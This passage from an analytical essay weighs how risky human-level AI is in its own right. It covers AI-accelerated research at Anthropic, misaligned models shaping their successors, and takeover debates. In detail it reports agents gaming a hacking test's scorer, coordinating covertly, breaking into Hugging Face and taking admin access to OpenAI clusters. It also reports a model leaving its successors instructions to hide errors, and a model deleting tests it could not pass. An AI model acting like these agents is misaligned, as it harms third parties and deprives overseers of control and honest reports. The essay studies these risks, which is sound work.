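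If he is right, the step from faster AI research to AI that could take over the world is much slower than many people assume. But AI companies aren't cut off from the economy, since they already have huge numbers of users, many of whom use AI at work, and can hire experts to set tasks and judge the results. Reed's exception for code is also worrying, because hacking is mostly a matter of code. A company that automated its research might quickly produce AI that was superhuman at breaking into computers but mediocre at negotiating or running factories. Such an AI would lack several of the skills a takeover seems to need, but would be much more dangerous than the human-level AI that built it.

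### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's list of what they could see, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, included scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and algorithmic progress, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

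METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

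Something other than the use of AI might have caused the acceleration. METR was confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power used for training. It estimated that the use of AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One of them may have been the arrival of reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to these models.

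Anthropic's staff reported much bigger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these informal polls very little weight, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made 55% of the work of producing a model go 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the whole process would go only twice as fast.

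The amount of code Anthropic's staff produce is further evidence of a large effect. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding tools must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The METR assessment also has weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and Reed thinks AI companies can improve performance on such tasks without improving much else. The old rate of progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. The acceleration is harder to see in released models, and the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times. Outsiders cannot test the unreleased models that raise the estimate to 1.9.

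Readers can't check most of the reasoning either, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. This worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that they give it access and free use of their models. It also notes that METR's own team disagreed about some of the estimates.

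Despite these problems, the assessment is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research before it can replace researchers. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report in May for overlooking that possibility. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy.

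The assessment gives much less evidence about r. A company that gave its staff a very useful new tool would see faster progress for a year whether r was 2 or 0.5, and a point on the index doesn't correspond to any fixed increase in A. A speed-up that kept growing while spending on chips grew at the same rate as before would be better evidence. METR saw no sign of serious limits on algorithms, data or computing power for experiments in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the limits several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

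### Who does the research?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to measure how much of the research is done by AI. The company rated its work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

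Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, which puts that share of the work at AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share had been below 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or higher. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was at AL5. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

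These figures fit with METR's. If the work Claude led had taken no time at all, and everything else had gone on at its old speed, Anthropic's research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

So Claude's leading role can't explain a doubling by itself, and much of the gain must have come from people doing their own work faster with Claude's help. Anthropic's staff told METR the same thing, but they also saw signs that AI working alone would soon matter more.

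People still decide most of what to try, and they check the results. The Decoder reports that people reviewing code have become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so further gains depend on whether AI can take over judgement as well as labour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

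Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. His projection extends a trend of only a few months, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. But in half a year Claude went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it, so it would be rash to assume that people will keep doing the rest for long.

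### Less time to prepare

Faster development could be dangerous even if every AI system doing the research followed its instructions. Companies would sooner build AI that nobody knows how to control, and would have done less safety research by then. Many leaders of AI companies accept this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They warn of a real risk that AI will improve too fast for people to understand or control it, and point out that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, disagreed.

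How much preparation is lost depends on whether safety research speeds up too. If people needed ten years of safety research to control superintelligence, and superintelligence was ten years away, they would finish just in time. If AI doubled the pace of development but not of safety research, superintelligence would arrive after five years, with half the research undone. If AI doubled the pace of both, people would still finish in time.

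Anthropic estimates that in one week in July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12% for research that AI agents drove themselves, so agents seem to do at least their share of safety work. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on people.

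Some preparation can't go much faster no matter how many AI researchers there are. Governments take years to negotiate treaties and pass laws, and people often learn which safeguards they need only after something goes wrong. This may be the most important drawback of a fast transition, because even a company that solved its own technical problems would depend on slower institutions to deal with companies that hadn't.

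People also understand less of the work as AI does more of it. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time worked on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. A monitoring system checked each action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most urgent cases to people, who have to trust the AI monitors to choose the right ones.

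### How an AI could shape its successors

A misaligned AI doing AI research could be dangerous even if it didn't speed up development. It might write training data that gave the next model the same aims, or hide experimental results that would have exposed its misalignment. In this way, an AI too weak to take over the world could help create one strong enough to do so. The members of Cotra's rogue swarm rely on this when they try to recruit each new model.

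An AI's flaws might also pass to its successors without any AI intending it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. OpenAI and Anthropic present their current rules for models as provisional, but the behaviour might outlast the rules. This could help people if companies get the behaviour right early, but it would make early mistakes harder to undo.

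To protect its aims deliberately, an AI would have to know that it was in training and that its answers would affect what came next. Models already notice when people are testing them, and this has changed the results of safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn that future models might use this kind of awareness to fake good behaviour during training.

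Developers correct models mainly through training. If a model gives whatever answers it thinks will keep training from changing its goals, training becomes less reliable, even if those goals are good, because developers no longer learn what the model would do otherwise.

At least one model has already tried to influence its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This crude method works only if a later version reads the instructions and follows them. Six researchers from Apollo Research, which evaluates the safety of AI models, will work inside OpenAI to study, among other things, whether models try to weaken people's control over later models. OpenAI will be able to limit how much of the evidence the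 researchers publish.

The notes don't show that a model could reliably install its own aims in a successor. Human researchers have trouble giving a model exactly the aims they want, and an AI with human-level research skills would have the same trouble.

### Would an AI want a smarter successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib uses this difficulty to argue against the feedback loop. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because it might not share their aims, and an AI should worry for the same reason. If it couldn't be sure of aligning its successor, it would risk the successor ignoring what it cared about or destroying it. So an AI clever enough to do the research and understand the danger might refuse to do it.

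An AI's reason to build a smarter successor depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose the AI alone could achieve one unit of what it values, a successor with the same aims could achieve ten, and a successor with different aims would achieve none. Building a successor is then worthwhile if the chance of shared aims is above 10%. An AI would be more cautious if it were risk-averse or could already get most of what it wanted. But an AI that expected to achieve almost nothing under human control might build a successor even if shared aims were unlikely.

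Salib's argument also matters less while people are in charge. Companies decide whether to build the next model, and today's AIs help because they are trained to be helpful, whatever they might think of being replaced. Even an AI that would prefer no successor would have a reason to tamper with the next model if it knew its company would build one anyway, because its choice would be between a successor it had influenced and one it hadn't.

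The AI could also try to stop the project. It might warn people that the next model would be dangerous, which would support those who want to slow down. Or it might secretly do its research badly. That would slow the feedback loop, but it would be strange to rely on, since people would have to hope that their AI was sabotaging them.

Some improvements carry no such risk for the AI. A method that lets the same model run on half as many chips doubles the number of copies that can run on the same hardware, without changing their goals. So Salib's argument applies best to training a new and smarter model, and hardly applies to making the existing one cheaper and faster. A misaligned AI might prefer to multiply itself, which would again raise the problem of a very large population of human-level AIs.

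### If people would have built it anyway

People were building more advanced AI long before AI could help them much, and they would probably continue without its help. So it would be a mistake to count all the risk from superintelligence as a risk from human-level AI. The fair comparison is with a world where AI is forbidden to do AI research but people carry on developing it themselves. Let H be the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century in that world. D is still the probability if progress stops at human level, and T the probability if development continues with AI's help. Then:

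T − D = (T − H) + (H − D)

T − H is the risk that AI adds by doing research, and H − D is the risk from more advanced AI that people would have built without AI's help.

If D is 2%, H is 20% and T is 30%, then AI's help with research adds 10 percentage points of risk. That is five times the direct risk, so human-level AI would be dangerous mainly because it helps to build more advanced AI. But if H is 29%, its help adds only 1 point, which is less than the direct risk. More advanced AI would still account for nearly all the risk overall, but the main danger of human-level AI would be what it could do by itself.

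The gap between H and T depends largely on what people would do with the extra time. If human researchers would take twenty years to reach superintelligence and AI could get there in three, the slower path would allow seventeen more years of safety research, lawmaking and experience with weaker systems. Those years could lower the risk a great deal, but they would lower it very little if nobody worked on the problem until superintelligence was close, or if the problem was too hard to solve in seventeen years. Human-level AI could even make H bigger than T if it helped safety research more than development.

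The risk from successors shaped by a misaligned AI belongs to T − H however long development takes, because it couldn't happen if only people did the research. The loss of understanding that comes from 30,000 agents doing work that people mostly don't see couldn't happen then either. If either is a large part of the danger, slowing AI development wouldn't be enough. Companies would also have to keep people, or AIs they had good reason to trust, in charge of training the next model.

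Some of T − H may not be due to human-level AI. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026 with AI that mostly assisted researchers and, according to METR, couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. If assistants like these take AI most of the way to superintelligence, much of the risk through AI development comes from AI that is still below human level at research.

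## What do the AI systems of 2026 show?

Today's AI is better than experts at some kinds of mental work and worse than an ordinary freelancer at others, so it gives only a rough preview of human-level AI. But in 2026, AI agents did things without permission that bear on whether human-level AI could be dangerous by itself.

### How close is AI to human level?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do paid computer work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects, worth $600 each on average, from 358 freelancers. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

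In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, released in November, scored 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Some of the rise up to July came from better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, but a sixteenfold increase in about a year is still very fast.

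A score of 41.3% also means that Fable 5.2 did worse than the freelancer on more than half the projects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole digital job. In these tasks, somebody has already decided what the client wants, which an employee often has to work out. A $600 project also probably takes days, not months. The index leaves out physical work, and nothing in it resembles building a political alliance or keeping a secret for years. So an AI could score 100% and still lack much of what a takeover seems to require.

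In other fields AI has already passed the experts. In September, according to the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Problems like this are precisely stated and have answers that people can check, and hacking has some of the same features. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to approved security teams, scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws.

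Experts disagree about how close AI is to matching people. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years or decades to match people comprehensively, and says people are still better at multitasking. The physicist Max Tegmark thinks we are very close to being outsmarted. West's example looks weak now, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand other agents. But Mitchell has a point about generality. Compared with a skilled person working from a computer, the best systems look close to human level but not there yet.

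### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally limit hacking because it wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

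Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among these. On 8 July, a stuck agent left a message on a shared internal service, asking others for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board.

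Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

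The agents were trying to pass the test, and they soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they had got the flags, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have handed in their flags at the start and received full marks.

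Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its peak. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. The researchers didn't have time to check these figures carefully. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) had described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution", which puts more weight on stealing answers than these figures do. Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat. In all three accounts, the agents cared about the test.

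The agents were surprisingly well organised. One, which had inherited another agent's notes, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents near the end of their runs for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. Many agreed, often because they thought they had already failed. Some agents began signing messages cryptographically so others could check who had sent them.

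They also knew they were doing something wrong. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and OpenAI found that some took destructive action to stop others from copying private data. When one agent proposed emailing a real researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first obeyed. But no agent tried to tell a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents in all the transcripts that considered it.

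### How it ended

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data, including five customer datasets. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, including the attack's eleven most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack, so it probably didn't stop them in response.

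Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses AI to pick out suspicious activity. The company wanted to study the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. GLM-5.2 helped its staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

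Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, to ask whether OpenAI was affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were responsible.

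OpenAI had missed earlier chances. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand how serious this was. They rebuilt the affected service, which erased the messages, and let the tests resume. Agents were communicating again by 8 July. OpenAI later calculated that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

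The company locked away the research model and paused some of its training. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's review found many smaller cases. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the company notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services. Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* lists a June intrusion into the public statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, where an agent reached files that weren't public, and a failed attempt to break into part of the US Education Department. Agents also left each other messages on outside websites, including, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, a high-school teacher's chemistry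 site. OpenAI told ITPro that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

Google, Meta and Anthropic also had incidents, but they traced theirs to test environments that someone had left connected to the internet by mistake. In Meta's case, a model called Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a real company during a hacking test and changed its internal systems. These cases are weaker evidence of AI escaping control, because the models already had internet access. But they show that a model given a hacking task may attack a real target if it can reach one.

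Anthropic's four cases also suggest that many incidents remain undiscovered. The company used AI to search 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth from January, which it came across in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Telling the Future cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases. With so many, a serious one might easily go unnoticed for months.

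Few of the cases seem to involve deliberate deception. The closest is one that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone who wasn't supposed to receive it. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

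### Do the incidents refute the claim?

The Hugging Face attack is most relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that AI copies would cooperate against people. The agents had different tasks and nobody told them to work together, yet of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. People who thought that copies would struggle to coordinate should now think coordination more likely. If someone raised their estimate of the chance that copies would cooperate in a takeover from 10% to 30%, their estimate of the risk from Karnofsky's scenario would triple. That risk might still be small, because the AIs would also need to secure a headquarters and defeat armies.

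However, cooperation was easy in this case. All the agents wanted to fool the same scorer, and helping others usually cost them little. It is much less clear that they would have helped with a plan to hurt people. The agents' silence is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each agent had independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting the others. The chance that none of 1,300 agents did so would still be substantial:

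0.999^1300 ≈ 0.27

So the incident can't rule out that a much larger conspiracy of AIs would leak. The agents' choices weren't independent, though, since they read each other's messages and came mostly from the same model. One agent with doubts about running unauthorised code went ahead after another wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes. That lack of independence makes it more likely that a large group would stay silent, and also that a good argument against the plan would spread.

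The attack also shows why AI that fails at most freelance projects can still be dangerous. A client needs a particular project done well, while hackers need only one success among many attempts. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1% chance of finding a way in, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one would succeed. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face, it shared it with the others, and hundreds were soon using it.

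Defenders of the claim can reply that the agents did not seek power for its own sake, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the sample, 66 of the 100 agents also sought credentials or shared infrastructure in general, for later use. This is the kind of behaviour that worries people about power-seeking AI, although here the aim was a test score.

Their better reply is that the agents never obtained anything they could keep. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and their stolen access stopped working as soon as its owners cancelled it. One agent that lost its access assumed that a service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. AI also helped the defenders, as the argument from rivalry predicts. Hugging Face used it to detect the attack and then to reconstruct it. Ordinary precautions would also have helped a great deal. OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less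 likely to attack infrastructure during the same test when given the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks the solution to such outbreaks is probably "as simple as engineering".

Huang may be right about outbreaks like this one, but OpenAI took eleven days to find out what was happening, and luck may have helped end the attack. Telling the Future cites Amodei's warning that a more capable swarm could have compromised the banking system or the internet. That warning would support the claim if "more capable" meant superintelligent. But the systems of July 2026 were still below human level at much computer work, so human-level AI would be more capable than the swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

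The incidents therefore make a modest difference. They are strong evidence that AI below human level can escape its developers' control for a while and cause expensive trouble. They are weak evidence that it could keep control of anything, and weaker evidence that it could kill or rule large numbers of people. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra takes the view that the attack was a major warning shot. That is compatible with this assessment, because her main worry is agents that take power with the help of smarter successors.

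### What would count as evidence of direct risk?

The UN's scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that standard, OpenAI did lose control in July. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also described the incident as a loss of control in November, saying that the agents had taken over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. But the definition includes temporary losses of control, and an existential catastrophe has to be permanent.

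Much stronger evidence would come from agents that people tried hard to shut down and couldn't. Such agents would probably need computers their developer didn't control and a way to pay for them. The July agents used another company's system as a base for their attack, but lost it when that company shut them out. If a group of agents kept itself running for a year despite a serious effort by governments to remove it, premise 1 would look much less secure, particularly if the group was growing.

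The agents' aims would matter too. The July agents might have lost interest in Hugging Face if somebody had shown them how the scorer worked. An AI would be much more worrying if it kept gathering resources after its task had ended, behaved well for months to gain a position it could exploit, or routinely deceived people. Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents constantly tried to fool automated checks but rarely seemed to try to fool people.

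To be evidence of takeover risk, the agents' actions would also have to affect something that people couldn't simply restore, such as who commands an army. Secretly steering a government's decisions would qualify, even if the agents never broke into a computer. So would persuading many people to protect the agents from being switched off, since a developer might then be unable to regain control without a political fight. This would count against the strong version of the claim only if the agents were at or below human level and had no help from a smarter successor.

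Researchers can look for some of these signs without waiting for a worse incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks investigators should ask, including whether an agent would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The July investigation didn't cover that question. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run new tests on the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it.

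## Does the distinction matter if human-level AI is soon surpassed?

If AI goes from human level to superintelligence within a few months, human-level AI will have very little time to do anything by itself. A dictator would struggle to build a permanent regime around it that quickly, and few people would forget how to run their own institutions. But companies and governments would still need to know whether human-level AI is dangerous itself or only as a step towards something smarter, because they would have to decide what to let it do in those months. They would have far more to decide if the period lasted for years.

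### Will AI stop at human level?

In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is confident that AI won't stay at human level for long, and it gives Go as an example. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game or how people play it, and surpassed every human player in three days.

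MIRI thinks people are far from the limit of what a mind can do. Transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire. Evolution couldn't easily give us bigger brains, because babies have to fit through the birth canal, but a company can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting more chips. MIRI imagines superintelligence as equivalent to at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people. Each would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, though slow experiments would limit their progress.

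These are good reasons to think AI can far surpass us, but weaker reasons to think it will do so quickly. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules always determine who won. Reed's argument about practice suggests progress will be slower in jobs where it is hard to tell whether a decision was right.

### How long did other skills take?

MIRI also writes that AI is vastly better than any human at a skill as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. When the essay appeared on LessWrong in August 2025, Greenblatt objected that this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and even Go. Another commenter defended the essay's main point but admitted that the sentence was exaggerated.

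| Skill | AI could do it | AI was far better than people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | mid-1960s | early 2000s | about 40 years |
| Go | 2009 | 2017 | about 8 years |
| Recognising a dog in a photo | 2012 | 2017 | about 5 years |
| Writing essays and code | about 2020 | not by August 2025 | at least 5 years |

The time between human-level and superhuman AI depends on which level of human performance you start from. If a job requires an error rate below 10%, AI wasn't good enough at recognising dogs until 2014 or 2015, and by then it was already faster and cheaper than any person. AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to slightly above the best in about a day of training.

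Greenblatt has also estimated how much extra computing power it takes to cross the human range. He puts a skilled person two standard deviations above the average for the field, and strongly superhuman AI about 7.5 above it. For Go, he thinks this probably took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI that matches the top human experts, he expects a tenfold increase in computing power to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, crossing the same distance would take

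10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much computing power

The computing power used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so this would take six and a half years at the current rate. Better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so they would shorten that time. If hardware and algorithms together gave a fiftyfold increase each year, it would take less than three years. Based on these very rough figures, the human-level period could easily last for years unless AI research speeds up a great deal.

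AI has since improved faster at mathematics than at most of the skills in the table. In July 2024, the best AI systems performed at the level of a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Yet AI was still worse than freelancers at much ordinary computer work. AI seems to be crossing the range of human ability at very different speeds in different kinds of work, so the period of human-level AI may have no clear beginning or end.

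### What a few years would be worth

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in the LessWrong discussion that the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence matters. If AIs about as good as people at programming, AI research and every other remote job exist for several years before superintelligence, it will be much more obvious to everyone how important AI is by the time superintelligence arrives. People could also use the human-level AIs for safety research, study them to learn when AIs become misaligned, and give them jobs that people wouldn't trust a superintelligence with. Shlegeris thinks these AIs might well be misaligned too, but that people could probably control them.

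He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, and thought that a three-year window would make one about three times less likely. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene. If Shlegeris considered such a window as likely as not, his figures would fit together like this:

0.5 × 52.5% + 0.5 × 17.5% = 35%

Risk would then be 35 percentage points lower in a world with a window than in one without, which is a larger reduction than most safety measures could achieve.

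Greenblatt was also more hopeful than MIRI. He thought it about 60% likely that AIs wouldn't generally scheme against their developers until somewhat after they surpassed the top experts at almost everything. He saw about a 35% chance that this would hold and that people would also have enough time to successfully hand over the work of aligning later systems to AI. He thought things could go well in other ways too.

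Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that extra time doesn't remove the main difficulty, which is that researchers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on AIs that could. He compared this to raising a dragon. Experience with a baby dragon might not prepare you to control one that can burn down your city, even if the dragon takes ten years to grow up. In his example, two dozen things change between the weak AIs and the dangerous ones. Researchers notice half of them early and find another six by looking hard. The last six take them by surprise, a third of their solutions fail, and everyone dies.

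Another commenter objected that if two thirds of the solutions still work, that might be plenty. Suppose there are six safeguards and each has a two-thirds chance of working. If humanity needs all six, it survives with a probability of

(2/3)^6 ≈ 0.09

If any one of them is enough, for example because a single alarm would lead the company to shut the AI down, the probability is

1 − (1/3)^6 ≈ 0.999

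Real safeguards wouldn't fail independently, and neither would the obstacles to a takeover. Still, Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on every safeguard having to work. If some of them are backups for others, the odds are much better.

The satellite comparison in the same discussion is harder to answer. It supposes that a satellite has one set of software for tests and another for launch, and that the law lets engineers run only the test version on the ground. Similarly, an AI clever enough to take over could probably tell a real opportunity from a staged one, so its good behaviour in a staged one would be little evidence of how it would behave in a real one.

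Shlegeris replied to Yudkowsky that AIs needn't start wanting to take over at the same time as they become able to. Individual people are often clever enough to plot against others but not to overpower humanity. If AIs start plotting while they are still about as capable as people, researchers can catch them and test remedies. If they start only once they are much better than people at everything, people will already have had very capable AIs that weren't plotting and could have asked them for help.

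The first half of this argument relies on premise 1. Catching human-level AIs plotting is useful only if their plots fail, so anyone who thinks that hundreds of millions of these AIs could take over should find the argument less comforting. If premise 1 is true, the human-level period is humanity's best opportunity to learn from its mistakes.

The Hugging Face attack was a mistake of this kind, but a warning helps only if companies act on it. Yudkowsky had already complained in 2025 that a Claude model was deleting tests it couldn't pass and that nobody had halted AI development in response.

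### Could the jump be much sharper?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects AI to spend almost no time at human level. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that large language models, which get most of their abilities by imitating human text, will never become superintelligent. He thinks somebody will eventually discover a different and far more efficient kind of AI.

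His main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building one fit into our small genome, and evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design that let people survive on the African savannah also let them invent farming, computers and rockets. So there must be a fairly simple learning method that can do all of this, although nobody yet knows how it works.

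Byrnes thinks that once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, researchers will need at most about 30 person-years of work to make it superintelligent. *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the step to take at most two years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run produces superintelligence. He thinks training might need only one gaming graphics card. The company that builds the AI might never sell a human-level version, because its engineers would have more to gain from improving it. He guesses that all this is 5 to 25 years away.

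If Byrnes is right, nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, and human-level AI adds little to it. People would discover the new method, perhaps using language models as a convenience, as they use programming libraries today. H, the risk if people develop advanced AI without AI's help, would therefore be almost as high as T. Direct risk would also be tiny, because human-level AI would exist only very briefly before being surpassed.

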